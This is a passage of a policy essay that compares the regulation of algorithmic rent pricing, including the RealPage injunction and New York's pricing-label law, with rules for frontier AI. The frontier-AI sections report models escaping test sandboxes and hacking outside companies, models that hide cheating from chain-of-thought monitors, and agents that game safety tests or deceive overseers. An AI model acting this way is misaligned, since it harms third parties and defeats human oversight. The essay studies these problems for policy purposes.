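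Caproni held that RealPage's recommendations are commercial speech, even though software generates them. Courts judge limits on commercial speech by intermediate scrutiny, not the strict scrutiny RealPage wanted. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial public interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. She found that RealPage would probably show that the provision fails this test, but called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought the company "marginally" likely to prevail.

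The fit is weakest where the law covers public data. Calder-Wang and Kim's study, probably the best evidence the state could use, measured the effects of software that pooled landlords' private records. It does not show that a program reading public listings raises rents. A law limited to private data would match the evidence better and would exempt a landlord who uses a chatbot to read public listings.

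In October the state asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). RealPage opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*), and no ruling had been reported by early December.

An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, whose recent decisions are mixed. In July 2026 it upheld a New York City law that bars landlords' brokers from charging tenants. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit rejects constitutional challenges to NYC broker fee law* notes that the judges thought the law burdened commercial speech but passed intermediate scrutiny. *Landlords lose appeal challenging NYC broker fee ban* (Pullano, 2026) reports that the city had shown that the fees harmed affordability and that the law would help. But the Second Circuit also struck down,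 under the same test, a city law that made food delivery apps share customer data with restaurants.

A third decision concerns New York's ban on giving legal advice without a law licence. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help people sued over debts. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that the ban regulated the volunteers' speech but was content neutral, so it needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. A state can therefore restrict advice in some circumstances, but it must justify the restriction, and Caproni doubted that New York had done so.

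Her ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but it gives defendants an argument against similar laws. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) describes a new wave of cases against landlords under city rules that may make liability easier to establish than it is under antitrust law. Devlin thinks laws that restrict pricing recommendations, including laws on personalised prices, are the most exposed to challenge.

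### A label instead of a ban

A year earlier, another judge on the same court had upheld a different New York law on pricing algorithms. The law requires a business that sets a price by algorithm using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued James in 2025, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that its members use algorithmic pricing to offer lower prices and that the label would mislead customers.

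The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. According to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025), the court applied a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The retailers did not claim that the required sentence was false, and the court said they could still use algorithmic pricing and express their own views about it. They appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending.

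The two laws faced different free-speech tests because one requires a one-sentence label and the other stops a landlord from acting on a recommendation. A label also lets sellers keep more useful software than a ban does, but it does much less about collusion. A buyer charged 0.60 instead of 0.50 would learn only that an algorithm had used personal data, and two colluding programs may not use any personal data.

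### Regulating advice and regulating conduct

The Supreme Court distinguished rules on prices from rules on speech in *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017). A law that made every deli charge $10 for a sandwich would regulate conduct, even though delis would have to rewrite their menus. The New York law in that case regulated speech, because it controlled how shops could describe a credit card surcharge rather than how much they could collect.

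Outcome rules, like the sandwich law, regulate prices. A rent cap or a fine for landlords who coordinate affects what tenants pay but does not restrict what a vendor may recommend. Such rules can face other constitutional challenges, but courts have given states wide latitude over prices since 1934, when the Supreme Court upheld New York's minimum price for milk. The regret audit would also require sellers to keep records and hand them over, which is probably easier to defend than a ban on advice.

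Free-speech law also permits bans on agreements, even though price fixers communicate in words. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court held that conduct does not become lawful just because people carry it out partly through language. That case also concerned restraint of trade, as a union had picketed an ice company to stop it from selling to non-union peddlers. RealPage accepts the principle, since it told the court in its own case that New York could enforce its existing antitrust laws.

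Among rules on methods, a ban on recommendations is the most exposed to a free-speech challenge. Limits on using rivals' private data resemble the restrictions that the Court struck down in *Sorrell*, although the justices suggested that a privacy law with only a few narrow exceptions would be a different case. The federal settlement avoids the question because RealPage agreed to it. A ban on a type of program might fare better. RealPage cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 decision in which the Second Circuit treated computer code as speech. But the court also upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

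RealPage and its critics also disagree about whether its recommendations are advice. In its brief, RealPage says that customers have always been free to reject them and often do. In response, Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* cites allegations from Arizona's lawsuit that landlords followed more than 90% of the recommendations, under pressure that included the threat of losing the software. If those allegations are true, the software was closer to setting rents than to advising on them. The federal settlement now forbids RealPage to discourage landlords from overriding the software, which protects tenants but also strengthens the company's claim to be giving advice.

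By the same reasoning, states would have a stronger case for regulating software that posts prices without human approval, since it gives no advice. But New York's law covers software only if it recommends prices.

### Europe's different limit

The First Amendment binds only American governments. EU law protects freedom of expression too, along with the freedom to conduct a business, but legislators may place proportionate limits on both. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides the EU's courts on these rights, gives governments wide discretion over commercial speech. In the 1989 *markt intern* case it upheld a German order against a trade bulletin that had criticised a mail-order firm, though only by its president's casting vote.

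The EU has required a label like New York's since 2022. A trader selling online must tell consumers when it has personalised a price through automated decision-making.

The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, used the system to notify competing agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to apply the cap. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew about the notice could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. The judges weighed the agencies' right to the presumption of innocence.

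Free-speech law can still limit European regulators when the firm is a publisher, as the German cartel office found when it questioned the fuel price reporters. A vendor that sends private recommendations to landlords would have more trouble claiming the protection courts give press sources.

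## What the comparison suggests for rules on frontier AI

Legislators face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can restrict how developers build these models, or they can regulate what the models do afterwards. Most of the laws passed since 2024 combine the two. They use the amount of training computation to determine which models they cover, but mostly require developers to plan, test and report.

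### Rules on how developers build a model

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations. A compute threshold is a number of these operations, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, above which legal duties apply. A developer with 10,000 chips that each do 500 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about 230.

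The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The same amendment did not change the threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*).

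California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, these developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, a plan for managing the worst risks (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The state opened registration on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

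Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just over the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they do little to regulate learning methods beyond setting the threshold.

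Two proposals would restrict training itself. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worry about agents that plan far ahead, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. That method rewards a program for results, as Q-learning rewards pricing programs for profit. A capable enough agent would have reason to deceive people and resist their control, because people could otherwise interfere with its reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Planning ahead also mattered for prices, since Calvano's programs set nearly competitive prices when they gave little weight to future profits.

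The other proposal concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers had one model read the reasoning of another that was learning to write code. The monitor caught far more cheating than when it saw only the code and commands. When the researchers then penalised the learner for writing down plans to cheat, it stopped writing many of them down but often kept cheating. In July 2025, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a large group of researchers from several laboratories urged developers to keep such reasoning readable. This is still only advice, but as a requirement it would be a method rule that protects evidence, much like the regret audit's requirement that sellers' software log its probabilities.

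### Rules on what a model does

New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Bot Mutiny notes that New York exempts the reports from its public records law.

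Victims can also sue. Ordinary negligence law covers AI developers, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a company whose servers a model had broken into would have to sue on other grounds.

Authorities may also be able to take a model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This contradicts the lawyer Barry Scannell, who told MLex (2026) that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models, has no power to restrict them. Scannell's other doubt, that a withdrawn model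 may still be available on the internet, is more convincing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States have proposed that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model when it poses a severe risk.

### Tests and audits before release

Tests of a model's abilities fall between the two kinds of rule. A tester looks at what the model does, as under an outcome rule, but in a laboratory and before anyone is harmed. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and request safeguards if the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Soares reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it and Meta did not.

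The main American commitment on audits is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set. The companies also choose their own auditors, whereas the Justice Department chooses RealPage's monitor.

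| Rule or proposal | What brings a developer under it | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Risk assessment, safeguards | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; revenue for the heaviest duties | Published framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
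| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; revenue for the heaviest duties | Registration, published framework, incident reports | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December |
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | How the developer trains the model, and with what resources | Not building it | Proposal |
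| No training against written reasoning | Any training that penalises it | Leaving the reasoning alone | Advice |
| Withdrawal of a model in the EU | Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Liability | Harm to someone who sues | Compensation | Existing law, with new EU product rules due on 9 December |

### When advance rules beat liability

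Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm afterwards with telling them in advance what precautions to take. He thought the better choice depended on whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

A small calculation shows how the second and third conditions work. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm H by p. It is worth taking if

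p × H > c.

A firm that owns assets worth A, and expects to lose in court with probability q, will take the precaution for its own sake only if

p × q × (the smaller of H and A) > c.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $30 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm, but it would save the developer at most $20 million, even if every victim would win in court, because the developer can't pay more than it is worth. The developer therefore skips it. Now suppose $3 million of safeguards would make a break-in that costs another company $50 million 10 percentage points less likely. The developer can pay those damages in full, so the safeguards save it $5 million in expected damages. It buys them without a rule requiring it to, unless it expects to avoid liability in more than 40% of cases.

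| Shavell's condition | Pricing software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Sellers know their costs, but may not know that their programs are colluding | Developers know their models best, but cannot measure the rarest risks well |
| Can the firm pay? | Usually, since it has collected the overcharge | Yes for a break-in, no for a catastrophe |
| Can it escape suit? | Often, if nobody can prove an agreement | Often, if the victim cannot trace the harm to a model |
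| What does it cost to run? | Advance checks on thousands of sellers are expensive | Advance checks on a few dozen developers are cheap |

For pricing, these conditions mostly favour liability. The third does not, partly because the law requires an agreement, a requirement that Kaplow's approach would remove. Private suits can also work when each victim loses little, as the renters' settlement with RealPage shows.

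For frontier AI, whether liability works depends on the size of the harm. It suits a break-in but not a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has no reason to make one less likely. Incident reports could help victims identify whom to sue, but New York has decided to keep them out of public records, which removes much of that help.

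The condition about knowledge counts against advance rules. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that regulation alone fails to produce the right level of care because the regulator knows too little, and liability alone fails because firms may be unable to pay or may escape suit. Using both is usually best. A regulator can set a minimum that it is sure of, and the threat of damages can push firms beyond it where they know more than the regulator.

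### What carries over from pricing

#### A poor predictor makes a poor trigger for a ban

Whether a pricing algorithm learned by trial and error turned out to be a poor predictor of high prices. Training compute is a better predictor of a model's abilities, because more training has generally produced more capable models, but it predicts harm much less well. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that compute thresholds miss the abilities a model gains from computation at runtime, when it can work on a problem for hours. It proposes looking instead at the length of the action sequences an agent carries out on its own.

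The harm can also depend on factors other than training. A seller's instructions change the prices a language model sets, and a frontier model's effects similarly depend on its instructions, its tools and whether it has internet access.

A threshold that predicts harm poorly does much less damage when it triggers a light duty, such as testing, than when it triggers a ban. Suppose 40 models pass a threshold and four of them could do serious harm. Testing all 40 at $5 million each would cost $200 million. Banning all 40 would take 36 harmless models from their users. Compute thresholds are therefore defensible for deciding whom to examine, which is how current laws mostly use them, but much less so for deciding what to forbid.

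#### Rules on inputs age

A rule that covered only Q-learning would already look dated, because sellers can now use a language model to set prices. Compute thresholds have the same problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take under 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a model could have that ability and still fall below even the European threshold.

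The threshold also catches models it was not meant for, because as chips get cheaper, more developers cross 10²⁵ with models well behind the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and lets it designate models that fall below it. This is better than a fixed number, but the Commission has to act each time. New York's grid operator avoids this by basing its limits on recent bids.

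#### Records of use can stand in for code

An inspector can learn even less from the billions of numbers inside a frontier model than from a pricing program's source code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make a small, outdated kind of model easier to follow by forcing most of its numbers to zero. But to find out what a frontier model did on a given day, an inspector would do better with a log of the instructions it received, its reasoning and the commands it issued.

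The Commission seems to agree. Its first requests to developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how developers monitor their models' use (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). These records would have the same problems as pricing logs. A developer can delete them or leave out an inconvenient session, so regulators would want something like the daily fingerprint that exposes later edits.

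The statistical part of the regret audit does not transfer well to frontier AI, because it depends on data from many sales. A regulator hopes never to see a catastrophe, so it can only count near misses and examine each one closely.

#### Tests can be gamed

Volkswagen made its cars cheat on the emissions test, and a seller would be behind a pricing program that cheated on a test. But a frontier AI model might cheat without its developer's knowledge. Researchers already study this by training a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, and Pistillo cites one such experiment. Cohen and colleagues think that testing sufficiently capable planning agents is unlikely to uncover their dangerous tendencies, because the agents have an incentive to hide them.

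Monitoring a model in real use and comparing the results with its tests is the equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on ordinary roads. The appeal not to train against a model's written reasoning matters because a model that has learned to leave its plans out of that reasoning would pass both the tests and the monitoring.

### What does not carry over

A seller can repay overcharges, even years later, as when tenants who paid too much in 2019 collect from a fund. An authority can therefore wait for good evidence, and an audit that clears a colluding seller does limited damage. The deaths described in New York's definition of catastrophic risk are irreversible, so an authority has to act before they happen and on weaker evidence. It will therefore sometimes restrict a model that would have caused no harm.

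Frontier developers are also much easier to find than the thousands of sellers that set prices with software. Training a model to 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 26,000 chips like those in the earlier example, plus a building and electricity. The Commission sent its first information requests to just over 30 companies. Soares puts the AI Office at 145 staff, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team, or about one per company. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Requiring paperwork from developers is also safer in American courts than limiting output might be, because it is more like the factual label that a New York court upheld than the ban on acting on rent recommendations that another judge blocked.

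This advantage lasts only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and the regulator again has to monitor thousands of users.

#### Harm before release

A pricing program that learns in a simulation doesn't overcharge anyone until a seller installs it, so a rule on prices can start with the first sale without missing any harm. Events in 2026 showed that frontier AI can cause harm before it is deployed.

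In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing them to. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The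 Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which recognised a test, these models did damage partly because they took the real world for one.

The American reporting laws would probably have missed most of this. Apart from actual catastrophes, California's definition of a critical safety incident covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, and deception by a model that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no deception would not qualify. The developers disclosed these cases anyway, but a regulator that wants to learn from near misses cannot rely on voluntary disclosure. California's law does better on planning, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and a duty that started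 only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), but it has said only that it is assessing the replies.

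Companies that want to stay outside the Act can point to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. They can also point to the definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, which leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model escapes before release, its developer has not offered it to anyone, so it is hard to argue that the developer placed it on the market.

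*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the exemptions already fit research practice badly, and that a scientist who publishes a model alongside a paper may no longer be exempt. Reading the exemptions more narrowly to catch two large companies would add to that uncertainty for universities, which is also a reason for caution.

The other side relies on the same article, which does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its tests to leave the laboratory.

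A better argument starts from how the developers were using the models before they escaped. The Act covers a system that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union, and Pistillo argues that this can include one that only the provider's staff use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act covers a frontier model that engineers already use to write code, and continues to cover it during later experiments. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

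Pistillo accepts that the exemption still protects work done before any deployment. To distinguish scientific research from product development, he borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, which favour small-scale research under controlled conditions. Training a model with a hidden flaw to see whether auditors can find it would qualify as science, but improving the training process for the next product would not. By that analogy, a test of a future product's hacking skills looks like product development, and a test that reaches other companies' servers is not under controlled conditions.

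So the answer probably depends on facts that only the companies know. They have a stronger case under the wording if the model was still being used only for tests, and a weaker one if staff had been working with it for weeks. It also matters that both companies are American. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU, and a later incident, in which an OpenAI model targeted a German website, did at least have a European victim.

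Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the broad reading of the exemption is right. A short amendment could leave research alone and require developers above the compute threshold to contain their tests and report any escape, whether or not a model is on sale.

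### Should the law restrict training itself?

The case for limiting the resources used to build frontier AI rests on the harms that liability cannot deter. If a sufficiently capable agent would hide its intentions until it could act on them, it would pass tests before release, incident reports would arrive too late and no court could make the developer pay. A limit on resources does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It would also be easier to enforce than any rule on pricing software, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide and few companies own them. Nisan and Zerah's result offers modest support by analogy, since it shows that some kinds of program cannot collude even if their owners want them to. Legislators may reasonably prefer such a guarantee when the worst outcome is irreversible.

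Opponents can answer that nobody knows which training methods produce the danger. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to make raw models useful, and it is much of the reason that models can now carry out long software tasks. A broad ban would remove useful models along with the risk, while a narrow one would let developers reach the same abilities another way. Pricing rules could fail similarly, since a rule against planning ahead would have missed Asker's programs, which reached high prices without planning ahead.

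The two sides disagree most about whether tests can be trusted, and the incidents of 2026 offer some evidence for each. The tests revealed alarming behaviour in models that made no attempt to hide it, which suggests that testing still works on models like these. But the tests also caused the harm, because testers can learn what a model would do only by giving it room to act. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns more capable agents, and OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning shows that developers could unintentionally teach a model to conceal its plans. Regulators could track concealment directly by requiring every incident report to state whether the model tried to hide what it was doing and to include the logs others would need to verify this.
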